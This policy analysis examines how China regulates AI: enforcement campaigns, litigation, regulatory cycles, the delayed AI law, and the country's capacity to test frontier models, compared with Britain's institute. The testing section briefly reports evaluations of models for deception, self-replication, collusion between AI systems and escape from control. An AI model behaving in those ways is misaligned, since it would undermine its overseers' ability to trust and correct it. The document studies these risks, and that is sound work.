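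Physical products fall under different rules. A self-driving car can injure someone directly, so courts are to apply product liability, which depends on whether the product was defective. Sun Haoliang, a legal scholar writing in Legal Daily, justifies the difference by arguing that generative AI mainly outputs information and does not itself cause bodily harm. That argument makes sense for defamation, but less so for a model that can operate software or write working attack code.

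Lawsuits have some advantages over campaigns. Victims receive the damages, whereas fines go to the state. They can sue when no campaign is running, and over violations that no official has put on a target list. The court can also act before a final judgment if waiting would cause irreparable harm. In China Youth Daily, the court official Si Yanli gave the example of someone whose face appears in a fabricated sex scandal. That person can ask for an injunction ordering the user, the platform or the AI provider to stop the spread.

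Private suits can also make developers disclose information. In copyright cases, the claimant has to show only that the AI system produced the disputed content and that this content closely resembles the original. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model runs. The court imposed this burden because only the developer has access to the evidence. The guidance does not extend the burden to safety disputes. If judges did so, developers would have to explain in court what they had tested, which they now do only in files for the regulator.

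People's Court Daily acknowledges that victims struggle to gather evidence, find nowhere to complain and face high legal costs. Opinion was too divided for the court to settle two of the most contested questions: whether AI output can have copyright and whether developers may train on protected works without permission.

The guidance is also lenient towards open-source developers. According to another People's Court Daily article, someone who gives away code modules and discloses their functions and safety risks may escape all liability. It is unclear whether a court would treat a large model's published weights as a "code module". If it did, the developer of a dangerous open-weight model could have a defence against claims from people harmed by its misuse.

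Lawsuits work well for harms with an identifiable victim who can show what happened, such as a stolen voice or a false accusation, but badly for frontier risks. The rule that a provider must act once notified does not help if the first misuse is catastrophic, and a company could not pay for the damage. Even so, courts consider potential risk and feasible precautions when deciding fault, so a developer that ignored a known danger might lose a case after a smaller accident, and other developers would take note.

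### Which violations draw action

The same violations recurred across 2025 and 2026: unlabelled AI content, fake news, impersonation, pornography, harm to children and services that never filed. Most are visible on a screen, so an inspector can see within minutes that a video has no label or check whether an app is on the public list of filings. Nearly all of them also concern content, the field in which the CAC has the longest experience.

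Shanghai's report on its part of the 2025 campaign listed six categories, including tools that undress people in photographs, cloning faces or voices without permission, and unregistered AI services, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). MLex's *China's financial hub intensifies AI cleanup, penalizes 4,200 accounts* (2026) reports that the city's summer 2026 operation covered seven categories, ranging from misinformation and obscenity to harm to minors.

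None of the four cases above, and none in the CAC's September report, involved *frontier risks* such as help with weapons, a serious cyberattack or a model that escaped control. The closest example is in the July report, which credits MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, with blocking attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software. The report also mentions that DeepSeek screens training data for malicious samples. The CAC presented both safety measures as good practice, and no company faced a penalty for lacking them.

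The filing requires no tests for such dangers, so an inspector working from the rules has no reason to open a case. The record would probably look the same whether the danger was small or large, so it doesn't show that Chinese companies have had no such failures or that regulators would ignore one.

### Are large companies treated like small ones?

The evidence is thin, but it suggests that companies are treated differently. ByteDance received a warning for breaking the labelling rules on three products. According to 羊城派, in the second phase of the 2026 campaign regulators pressed the operators of Doubao (ByteDance), Yuanbao (Tencent), Qwen (Alibaba) and Ernie Bot (Baidu) to carry out special self-checks and improve their blocking of content harmful to children. The CAC's own report lists the same four chatbots among the services that had responded actively to the campaign. Xinhua's *China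 cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) repeated this account for foreign readers, without suggesting that the companies had done anything wrong.

Smaller services seem to be treated more harshly. In July the CAC reported on the campaign to label short videos, which also covers staged scenes made without AI. Major platforms had removed more than 241,000 videos and penalised 21,000 accounts, while local regulators had summoned "some small and medium platforms" for lax labelling, according to Beijing News. The agent services whose names were masked risked closure if they did not comply, and the only prison sentences among the four cases went to the developers of a small app.

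Large companies may receive lighter penalties partly for reasons other than favoritism. They employ thousands of moderators and lawyers, so they can fix a fault quickly, and a regulator has no need to fine a company that complies after a phone call. Comparing ByteDance with Alien Chat is also not a fair test, because a missing label is less serious than selling pornography. A fair test would compare the published penalties for a large and a small company that committed the same violation at about the same time, but the CAC publishes too little to allow this.

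Size does not guarantee safety either. DiDi was the dominant ride-hailing company in China when the CAC removed its apps from app stores. The large AI developers seem to be safe because they cooperate and because the leadership wants their products to succeed, but either of these could change quickly.

### What removal totals cannot show

The totals are large, but they count only actions taken, and nobody has published a count of the violations missed. They therefore don't show what share of violating content was removed. The six million items removed during the first phase of the 2026 campaign would be 60% of the total if there were 10 million violating items online, but only 1% if there were 600 million.

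Growth is equally hard to interpret. Between the first phase of the 2025 campaign and that of 2026, removals rose about sixfold, penalised accounts sevenfold and products fourfold. Regulators may have worked harder, but people were also making far more AI content, platforms had better detection software, and the target list was different. The totals could have risen whether enforcement was improving, standing still or falling behind.

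What counts as one "AI product" also varies, from a chatbot with millions of users to an agent that somebody put together in an afternoon. The 14,000 products of the first phase are more than six times the roughly 2,200 services on the CAC's filing and registration lists at the end of October, so many of them were probably minor. In mid-June 2025, Shanghai reported removing more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 agents. Eight days later, the central government reported national totals of 960,000 items and 3,500 products. Taken at face value, Shanghai accounted for some 85% of the items and 77% of the products. This may be because it hosts large platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, but the two offices may also have counted differently.

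A platform that has to show results before a deadline has good reason to delete too much, but none of the published figures shows how many lawful posts platforms deleted or how many users won an appeal.

Officials could produce a better measure without much difficulty by drawing a random sample of, say, 10,000 AI-generated videos before a campaign and another six months after it, and publishing the share without labels each time. The results would show whether companies had changed their behaviour and whether the change lasted once the inspectors had moved on. Regulators would have to test models directly for dangerous capabilities, because even a careful sample of public content would miss them. A model that can break into networks, for example, may leave no trace on a video platform.

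## Why does regulation tighten and loosen?

Chinese regulators' legal powers change slowly, but how forcefully they use them can change within days. The Anti-Monopoly Law took effect in 2008, and for more than a decade officials applied it gently to internet companies. In April 2021, the competition regulator fined the e-commerce company Alibaba $2.8 billion. The regulator acted more forcefully because the leadership had decided to bring the large platforms under control, not because its own capacity had suddenly grown.

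### Angela Zhang's model

Angela Zhang, a legal scholar who studies Chinese competition policy, explains these swings with her dynamic pyramid model. She set it out in her book *High Wire* (2024) and summarised it in an interview with Hendrix, *How China Regulates Tech* (2024). The model has three parts. *Hierarchy* means that regulators answer to the leaders who decide their careers. *Volatility* means that policy swings between neglect and severity. *Fragility* means that severe measures have side effects that later force the leadership to reverse them.

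Put together, they produce a cycle:

1. The leadership supports an industry or sends unclear signals about it. Regulators do little, because acting might contradict their superiors.
2. Problems build up until something alarms the leadership.
3. The leadership signals that it wants tighter control. Agencies hurry to show their loyalty, and many go too far.
4. Investors take fright, and the economic damage exceeds what anyone intended.
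5. News of the damage reaches the top late, because officials lose or distort information as it passes up the hierarchy.
6. The leadership finally sees the problem and retreats, often abruptly.

Zhang finds the same pattern in China's handling of Covid-19, which went from inaction to severe lockdowns to the sudden end of nearly all restrictions. In the model, an official who stays quiet in the first step and overreacts in the third is responding sensibly to the people who judge him.

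### The platform crackdown of 2020 to 2022

In October 2020 Ant Group, Alibaba's financial technology affiliate, was days away from the world's largest share offering. Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, then gave a speech that challenged the legitimacy of China's financial regulation, as HKU Bulletin's *China's Jumpy Take on Tech* (2022) recounts. On 2 November, four financial regulators published draft rules that would require online lenders to fund at least 30% of any loan made jointly with a bank. The next day, the authorities halted the offering.

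Many Western headlines presented this as punishment for Ma. Zhang thinks the regulators were mostly worried about Ant itself. The company described itself as a technology firm, which helped it avoid financial licences and earned it a valuation of about $320 billion, more than that of the bank JPMorgan. If Ant had failed, the damage could have spread through the financial system. But Zhang accepts that the speech helped bring the matter to the top leadership, which then saw that it was losing control of a whole industry.

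About a week after the halt, the competition regulator published draft guidelines on platforms, and officials responsible for banking, data security and education followed with their own measures. On Christmas Eve the competition regulator announced in a single sentence that it was investigating Alibaba. The company's shares fell by more than 13% on the next trading day, a loss of over $100 billion. Four months later the regulator fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, the largest antitrust fine in Chinese history, and the shares rose by about 7%. Investors had evidently feared open-ended political trouble far more than the fine. The low maximum fines in China's AI rules are therefore a poor guide to how much regulators can hurt a company.

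The crackdown cost technology companies more than $1 trillion in market value. In Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More…*, Zhang said that it brought few if any benefits and seemed to have strengthened the dominant firms it was meant to restrain. She dated the first clear signals of easing to early 2022, about 18 months after the crackdown began.

The sequence matches the model closely, but Zhang developed the model while studying this crackdown, so the match is not an independent test. The retreat was also less orderly than the model suggests, since the CAC fined DiDi in July 2022, months after the easing began.

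### How the 2023 draft became softer

AI offers a fairer test. The CAC published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT launched, and the final version in July. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) compares the two versions.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final version, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal and business use | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the public cannot use the service |
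| Accuracy of training data and output | Provider must ensure it | Provider must take appropriate measures |
| Model that produces illegal content | Provider must retrain it within three months | No deadline |
| Users who misuse the service | Provider must suspend or end their access, even for breaches of social or commercial ethics | Provider may warn them or limit functions; only illegal acts count |
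| Profiling of users | Banned | Ban removed |

The second row matters most to developers. Under the draft, a provider would have broken the rules whenever its chatbot made something up, but under the final version the provider breaks them only if it has been careless.

According to Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), scholars pressed for these changes by holding roundtables and publishing specific amendments, while technology companies, particularly Baidu, lobbied quietly. The timing favored them because the economy had grown by only 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment had reached 21.3% in June 2023, and new US export controls threatened the supply of advanced chips. The growth-minded NDRC signed the final rules directly after the CAC. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan summed up the new mood in an article on the rules whose title called the failure to develop the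 greatest insecurity.

In Angela Zhang's view, the softer text also signalled to officials, judges and investors that the supporters of growth had won the argument. Later events are consistent with this view. In September 2023 the CAC proposed dropping security checks for most transfers of data abroad. In November a Beijing court granted copyright in an AI-generated image, and the presiding judge said this would encourage people to use AI. Lawyers told Zhang that by the end of the year many AI companies that had previously needed a licence only had to register with a local office.

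The loosening fits the model, but the steps before it do not. The CAC did not wait for a crisis, and by February 2023 the authorities had already told Tencent and Ant not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. Zhang's own paper helps explain this, since it describes a state that strictly controls information but is lenient about most other things. The cycle seems to describe regulation in those other areas much better than it describes information control.

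Complaints about the draft also reached decision-makers in three months, whereas news of the damage from the platform crackdown took more than a year. This was probably because there was a public consultation and companies knew whom to contact. People who might suffer from a lax rule have no such lobby, so the leadership may learn about the harm from regulating AI sooner than the harm from leaving it unregulated.

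### Four phases of AI policy

Zhang's model explains why swings in regulation are large and late, but it explains less about when they begin. Carnegie's researchers argue that the leadership tightens control when the economy is growing and Chinese technology looks strong, and loosens it when both look weak.

| Phase | Economic growth | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | About 6.5% a year | Catching up | Minimal |
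| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Level with the US, or ahead in some fields | Platform crackdown; first AI rules |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Softer AI rules |
| "Crossroads", from early 2025 | Weak | Near the frontier, after DeepSeek | Labelling rules; otherwise undecided in mid-2025 |

The two middle phases support the theory. The first is harder to explain, because growth was healthy while leaders thought China was behind, and the theory has no rule for which factor should prevail. The crackdown also began in a year of unusually low growth. With only four phases, it is easy to find a pattern in hindsight.

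The Carnegie Endowment mentions another possible reason for the looser period. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a forbidden remark about Tiananmen does less political damage in a chat than in a post that millions share. Regulators had also grown more confident that companies could keep their models' answers within bounds. On this view, the CAC relaxed partly because it was less worried, and that would have been reasonable regardless of the economy.

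### The tightening of 2026

In June 2024 Zhang predicted that Chinese AI regulation would stay "very lax" until "something really bad happened". A year later, Carnegie's paper suggested that controls might tighten if the economy improved. By late 2026 regulation had become stricter in several respects, although neither condition had clearly been met. No AI disaster in China is publicly known to have prompted the change. NDRC officials were still acknowledging economic difficulties at the end of July, and the main index of Chinese shares had fallen by more than 9% in under four weeks that summer.

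The year brought higher penalties in the Cybersecurity Law, ethics committees, rules on AI companions and a four-month enforcement campaign. Writing for the Sinica Podcast in July, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China concluded from a speech by Xi Jinping that regulation was becoming a higher priority for Beijing and that stability now ranked ahead of near-term gains. In September the minister of state security called for a system to control AI risks to be created quickly, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

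AI Safety in China compared the final rules on AI companions with the draft of December 2025 and found them easier to comply with in most respects. The draft covered all human-like AI, while the final rules cover only services that offer continuous emotional interaction and expressly exclude tutoring bots and productivity tools. The draft would have required a human to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal. The final version calls for "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. Only the protection of children became stricter, with separate modes for different age groups and parental consent for users under 14.

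Filings also support this view. The CAC accepted 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Its published totals imply another 446 in 2025 and 497 in the first ten months of 2026, so the monthly average rose from about 20 in 2024 to 37 and then to 50. More companies may have applied, and some may have received refusals, which are not published. Still, the CAC would probably not have accepted this many services if it were holding back large numbers of products.

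So in 2026 the state tightened regulation mainly where this did little to slow growth. Few companies, for example, depend on selling virtual partners to minors. Zhang could fairly reply that her forecast still stands, since nothing in 2026 resembled the treatment of Alibaba. She could also point out that the alarm may come from abroad, since Anthropic's Mythos models worried governments well beyond the United States. But a forecast that fits both a quiet year and a busy one is hard to test. It would help to agree beforehand on what counts as the end of lax regulation, such as an order delaying a leading company's model for months.

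The model's most troubling implication is that regulation may come too late for the gravest AI dangers. Zhang expects the leadership to act decisively once a danger is obvious, because failing to do so would damage its legitimacy. But many of the gravest dangers are uncertain until they occur, and she warns that by then the harm may be irreversible. A state can recover from regulating online lending too late, but it may not recover in the same way from an AI system that has already escaped control or spread too widely to be recalled.

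### The long wait for an AI law

A comprehensive AI law would make the state's policy harder to reverse. Zhang argues that legislation is a more credible signal than ordinary policy in China because more powerful institutions have to agree on it. Zhang considers national laws the most credible because many agencies and courts apply them. This credibility is a reason to want an AI law, but a leadership that values its freedom to change course may prefer to delay one for the same reason.

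The State Council included an AI law in its legislative plan for 2023. That July, Sheehan expected China to keep issuing narrow rules while it prepared the law, and thought that tools such as the algorithm registry would make the law easier to write. In August a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model text. Zhang warned early in 2024 that drafting and public consultation "could still be years away". The government did delay the law as growth became the priority, and kept adding to its existing rules. The October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added a single article on AI.

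Scholars continued drafting without the government. A second group, at the China University of Political Science and Law, wrote a draft of around 30 pages, about as long as the Academy's. A third, at Nanjing University, released a 13-page "basic law" on 9 April 2026. Its lead author, Chen Kun, wants four parallel laws, with this one setting the principles and the others covering risk, innovation and the state's use of AI. Among other things, the Nanjing draft would ban large-scale unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of minors, give rights to people affected by AI, and limit the state's own systems. Its high-risk category includes AI in hospitals, courts and critical infrastructure, and systems whose capacity for social mobilisation or mass dissemination could cause systemic risk. Scholars at Zhejiang University added another draft in October 2026.

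None of these drafts is binding, and officials disagreed about whether China needed the law at all, or at least allowed public debate about it. In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, promised to speed up research on AI legislation that year. In April, two articles in state media opposed a unified law. One said conditions were not ripe, and the other said a systematic AI law was inadvisable because it would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. By 5 July, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) was again reporting that China intended to speed up legislation. On 31 July an NDRC spokesman promised to speed up the AI law, as 信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reported.

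The NDRC repeated the promise in more detail on 3 November, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, said that China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation and build the "four beams and eight pillars" (an idiom for the main frame of a house) of a legal system for AI. Wang also promised further laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, as well as safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

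"Foundational" could mean a short statement of principles like the Nanjing draft, while "comprehensive" suggests something longer. The phrase about the whole life cycle could be important, since filing currently covers only services that reach the public. But Wang attached the phrase to standards and ethical norms, which may not bind companies. There was no date for a draft. At the same press conference, the NDRC promised to deepen and expand "AI+", the national drive to spread AI through the economy, according to People's Daily Online's *中国、AIの発展速度と応用規模で世界をリード* (2026).

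The planning agency's new support for the law is encouraging, because the agency promotes economic growth. But officials had already promised in March and July to speed the law up, so a fourth promise would add little. A published draft or a date for the first reading would be much better evidence of progress.

### Local officials and favoured companies

The delay also affects the provinces and cities. Shenzhen and Shanghai both passed AI regulations in 2022 that require advance assessment of high-risk AI, but neither explains how to decide which systems are high-risk. Zhang suggests that local governments avoid stricter rules partly because a later national law might contradict them. She writes that many of the restrictive provisions look like formalities in practice.

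Local governments also have their own reasons to be lenient. Officials win promotion by pleasing their superiors, and for years Beijing has wanted growth and technology. Successful AI companies bring a city investment, tax revenue and prestige, so cities compete for them. In 2024 at least 17 city governments pledged vouchers to help start-ups pay for computing power. The north-eastern province of Liaoning responded to "AI+" by setting a target of 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) for its AI industry by 2027.

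These same governments enforce much of the law, including the first review of model filings. A province bears the whole loss of business when its office delays a local company's model, and the company may move to a city with more lenient officials, but most of the harm from approving a dangerous model may fall elsewhere. Economists call this an *externality*, and China has had the same problem with local enforcement of pollution rules.

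In May 2023, Beijing was home to 38 of the country's 70 large language models. Filings there take two months on average, which may reflect better paperwork or a lighter review, and it is hard to tell which from outside. In Zhejiang, where DeepSeek is based, provincial authorities reportedly screen investors before they can meet the company's leaders and have told headhunters to stop approaching its staff. Officials who guard a company this closely would find it awkward to announce that its model was unsafe.

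The CAC's second review of each filing gives the central government some protection against this, as do its campaigns, which temporarily change what local officials gain from enforcement. But a city loses almost nothing by deleting fake videos, while it would lose a lot by holding back the best model of its best company. No campaign has yet required a city to do that.

Zhang bases this argument on incentives. The evidence is the text of local rules and the rewards officials face, and it includes no case in which a provincial office knowingly approved an unsafe model.

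### Does regulation hold Chinese AI back?

Officials who loosen the rules usually believe that regulation slows AI development, and many people outside China agree. In 2023 industry experts warned that the long list of duties on Chinese developers could hinder innovation. American opponents of regulation argue that the United States would fall behind China if it imposed rules of its own. In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an AI testing order for this reason, then signed a slimmer version two weeks later.

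Sheehan (2026) replied in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that China had largely caught up with the United States during four years in which it had the world's most burdensome AI regulations. He partly credited China's approach to regulation, which officials call "small, fast, flexible." They write narrow rules quickly, reuse the tools of earlier ones, and leave the details to technical standards that companies help to draft. Regulators also learned from years of meetings with developers, which made enforcement more reasonable.

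Sheehan concedes that the testing requirements slowed Chinese releases at first. Some companies waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. He also concedes that regulation did not cause China to catch up. He thinks that researchers, capital and computing power matter far more than policy, and that American companies have regained some of their lead over the past year because they have more capital and computing power.

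DeepSeek shook Silicon Valley in early 2025 despite China's heavy rules on releasing AI, so the strongest version of the claim, that such rules make it impossible to compete, is false. But the comparison cannot show that the rules did no harm, because nobody can observe China without them. Without the rules, China might have caught up a year earlier, or some of the companies that gave up might have become strong.

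Sheehan and Zhang also disagree about how strict the rules are. Sheehan describes them as the world's most burdensome, while Zhang describes a lenient regime that may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over European and American rivals. Both descriptions can be accurate because they concern different things. Companies have heavy duties to control what their chatbots say, but they do not have to file anything to train and test a model internally, however powerful it is. The rules therefore barely affected the research that Chinese companies needed to catch up. On this reading, China's experience shows that a country can police what its chatbots say and still build good ones. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of rules that would delay training or keep a dangerous model off the market, in China or elsewhere.

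The platform crackdown may be the better warning about the economic harm regulation can do. Zhang believes that it widened the gap between Chinese and American technology giants, because investors withdrew and entrepreneurs became discouraged. The discovery that a company could lose $100 billion over a one-sentence announcement frightened them more than any particular rule did. If so, steady, predictable safety requirements might harm China's AI industry less than another long period of neglect followed by a sudden campaign.

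## Can China's regulators test advanced models themselves?

Safety requirements can be steady and predictable only if someone can check whether a model meets them. When a company files a chatbot with regulators, it runs the content tests itself and officials read the results. For frontier risks, such as serious cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, China has laboratories that can test models and agencies that can punish companies, but no public body is known to do both.

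### What a regulator would need

To test for frontier risks itself, a regulator would need:

1. Access to the model before release, preferably including a version without safety filters, because filters can hide an ability that a determined user later uncovers.
2. Evaluators who understand both how models work and how, for example, someone breaks into a network.
3. Enough computing power to run the model many times.
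4. Test methods, with limits set before anyone sees the results.
5. Authority to delay or stop a release when a model fails.

A model's test results can depend on how much computing power the tester has. Britain's AI Security Institute warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can make a model look safer than it is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Suppose an AI agent has a 2% chance of completing a break-in on any one attempt. A tester with enough computing power for ten attempts has about an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, while one with enough for 200 has about a 98% chance.

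China is short of the best chips, but this is unlikely to be the main obstacle to testing advanced models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that practitioners at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026 described Huawei's AI chips as roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Several people there argued that US chip restrictions undermine safety by leaving Chinese developers with less computing power for testing. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and testing a model generally takes far less computing power than training it. The state plans the country's data centres and could probably equip a testing body if it wanted one.

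### CnAISDA, the network that represents China

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Its backers introduced it as China's version of the AI safety institutes that the British and American governments had set up to test advanced models. But CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, and its main function is to represent China in discussions abroad. It is not a government agency and does not test models.

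The July 2026 account by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) names eight founding institutions:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which both develop and test models
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which are research institutes
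- CAICT, the testing body under MIIT, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), a research and services body that also belongs to MIIT

Unlike the others, CCID had done little work on AI. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, suggest that it may provide administrative support, as it does for industry associations, or represent development interests against safety interests.

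The people behind the network had worked on AI risk for years. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and has warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua, advises the State Council. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has briefed the UN Security Council on AI. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, announced the network, although its website did not mention her.

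After Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing during 2024 to become the Chinese counterpart. By forming a network, the government did not have to choose between them. China's network also gave it a way into discussions among the foreign institutes, whose international network had initially left China out, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out.

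In June 2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its address and phone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

CnAISDA's relationship to the government is also unclear. Fu wrote that it was established "with government support". Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not determine which agency provided the support, though they thought the NDRC was one possibility. This ambiguity benefits Beijing, which can send respected scientists to meetings abroad without being bound by what they say there.

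By mid-2026 CnAISDA was talking much more about testing. On 18 July it held a closed discussion with more than 70 participants from China and abroad on how to evaluate frontier models and recognise one another's standards. Yao presented Tsinghua's work on automated evaluation, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a scale for judging how well an organisation manages AI safety. But the hosts still described CnAISDA as a "collaborative network" and a platform for dialogue. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of both countries' institutions, likewise found that some members do the testing, not the network itself.

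### What the Shanghai AI Laboratory can do

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own large models, is probably the strongest of those members. Its evaluation platform, OpenCompass, covers hundreds of tests of language models and of models that also handle images. Triolo, who attended the conference, considers the laboratory China's closest equivalent to an engineering-focused evaluation body. Training models gives its researchers experience that outsiders can't easily get by querying a finished chatbot.

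In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, the safety consultancy, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets two limits for each danger. Crossing the *yellow line* is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Crossing the *red line* means the developer should suspend deployment, development or both.

The laboratory then tested recent models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion. The testers could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

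This is a real attempt to measure frontier risks, unlike a content test that counts bad answers. However, the reassuring result on cyberattacks is for models from mid-2025. More recently, Britain's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found their cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A Chinese regulator relying on the 2025 results would be using badly outdated evidence.

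The uncertain result on biological and chemical risks shows a different weakness. To judge whether a chatbot's advice would help someone make a weapon, testers need specialists and sometimes secret information. In the United States, the nuclear weapons laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a classified setting since April 2024. Asia Society found no sign that China's technical institutions had comparable links with the country's cybersecurity and biosecurity experts, or with the police units that could arrange tests under controlled conditions. Such links could exist in secret, especially in the military or the Ministry of State Security, but a civilian regulator might not benefit from them.

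Beijing also has its own testers. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, directed by Zeng Yi, has a benchmark called ForesightSafety Bench that covers autonomous agents and catastrophic risks. Tsinghua concentrates on international standards. Triolo describes a division of labour in which Shanghai builds the testing infrastructure and Beijing works out which risks to test for and why.

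### CAICT, the MIIT benchmark and TC260

The bodies closer to the regulators have done less work on frontier risks. CAICT tests for some of these risks, but also for more conventional concerns, such as output that damages China's national image. Singer and colleagues found that evaluations by CnAISDA's members ranged from content checks like these to tests of whether a model would help a user make dangerous chemicals, and that the quality of the evaluations was sometimes unclear. CAICT is useful to regulators partly because it already has ties to MIIT and the CAC.

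On 13 July 2026 another body under MIIT, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, invited companies and experts to help build a new safety benchmark, with applications due the next day. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the centre said existing frameworks could not meet the needs of safety governance. The benchmark will combine automated stress tests with human checks and cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness.

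The announced scope of the centre's new benchmark is 31 risks in five categories. The national standard that companies use for filing has the same numbers, so the centre has probably adopted its list. If so, the benchmark may measure those risks better, including by trying to trick models into ignoring their safeguards, but it will add no separate test for cyberattacks or weapons. Tests run by officials' own specialists would still be an improvement on reading a developer's file.

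TC260 works on methods rather than particular models. On 12 and 13 May 2026, its AI safety working group met in Shanghai to discuss 16 proposed national standards, with more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attending, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). A group that large can draw on most of the country's expertise, but many of those experts presumably work for companies that would have to meet the standards, which would make it hard to agree on a test that might block a leading model.

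TC260 has also issued an emergency response guideline for providers of generative AI services, which covers how to classify and handle incidents. It mostly applies after something has gone wrong. That would help if a chatbot started leaking personal data, because the provider could switch it off, but much less if an open-weight model proved dangerous, because nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

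### How Britain's institute compares

CnAISDA was introduced as a "safety institute", and the UK AI Security Institute is a useful comparison because it does the work that name suggests. It has tested frontier models since November 2023, and techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) put the number tested at more than 30 after two years. The other figures below for the UK institute come mainly from its own description, and those for CnAISDA from Singer and colleagues.

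| | UK AI Security Institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Part of a government department | Network of eight institutions |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | No dedicated staff apparent in June 2025 |
| Budget | £66 million a year (about $90 million) | No separate budget apparent in June 2025 |
| Computing power | Priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion | No separate resources apparent; some members have their own |
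| Models tested | More than 30 by December 2025 | None; some members test models |
| Access before release | Yes, by agreement with companies | None known |
| Legal power to demand a model | None | None |

The funding gap is growing. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is nearly twice the institute's yearly budget, though the announcement gave no timeframe for spending it.

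Comparing the institute with CnAISDA alone exaggerates China's weakness. It would be fairer to also count the testers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the institutes in Beijing, which would narrow the gap by an unknown amount. China would still have no team whose only job is to test other people's models for the government.

Britain's institute also has a serious weakness. It depends on the goodwill of the companies, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access only after 17 days. The British government has since begun to consider stronger legal protections against AI risks, including ways to report serious incidents and near misses, according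 to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

China has jurisdiction over its leading developers, which are Chinese companies that depend on the state for permission to operate. If Beijing required Alibaba or DeepSeek to hand over each new model a month before release, no foreign government could easily get in the way. But China has yet to build a testing body comparable to Britain's, which has the expertise but lacks jurisdiction over most of the major AI companies.

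### Expertise in one place, authority in another

Asia Society calls this problem the "expertise-authority gap" because the people who know how to test a frontier model lack the power to act on the results, while the agencies with that power don't know how to test. The United States has the same problem. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models from the main American developers only with their consent and cannot block a release. The June 2026 executive order asks developers to voluntarily provide up to 30 days of access before release.

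American testers have spent years working closely with developers. CnAISDA seems to have good relations with Chinese companies, but Asia Society did not find that CnAISDA's testers had a comparable presence inside them. American testers therefore mostly lack authority, while Chinese testers would need both more authority and more expertise.

In China, the two are divided roughly as follows.

| Body | Testing for frontier risks | Power over a developer |
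|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Broad tests of frontier risks | None known |
| CAICT | Some tests | None of its own |
| TC260 | Writes methods and standards | Indirect, when regulators rely on its standards |
| CAC | Reviews developers' files | Can withhold a filing or suspend a public service |
| Ministry of Commerce | None known | Export controls |
| Police and state security | Strong cyber expertise; no published model tests | Investigation and enforcement under security laws |

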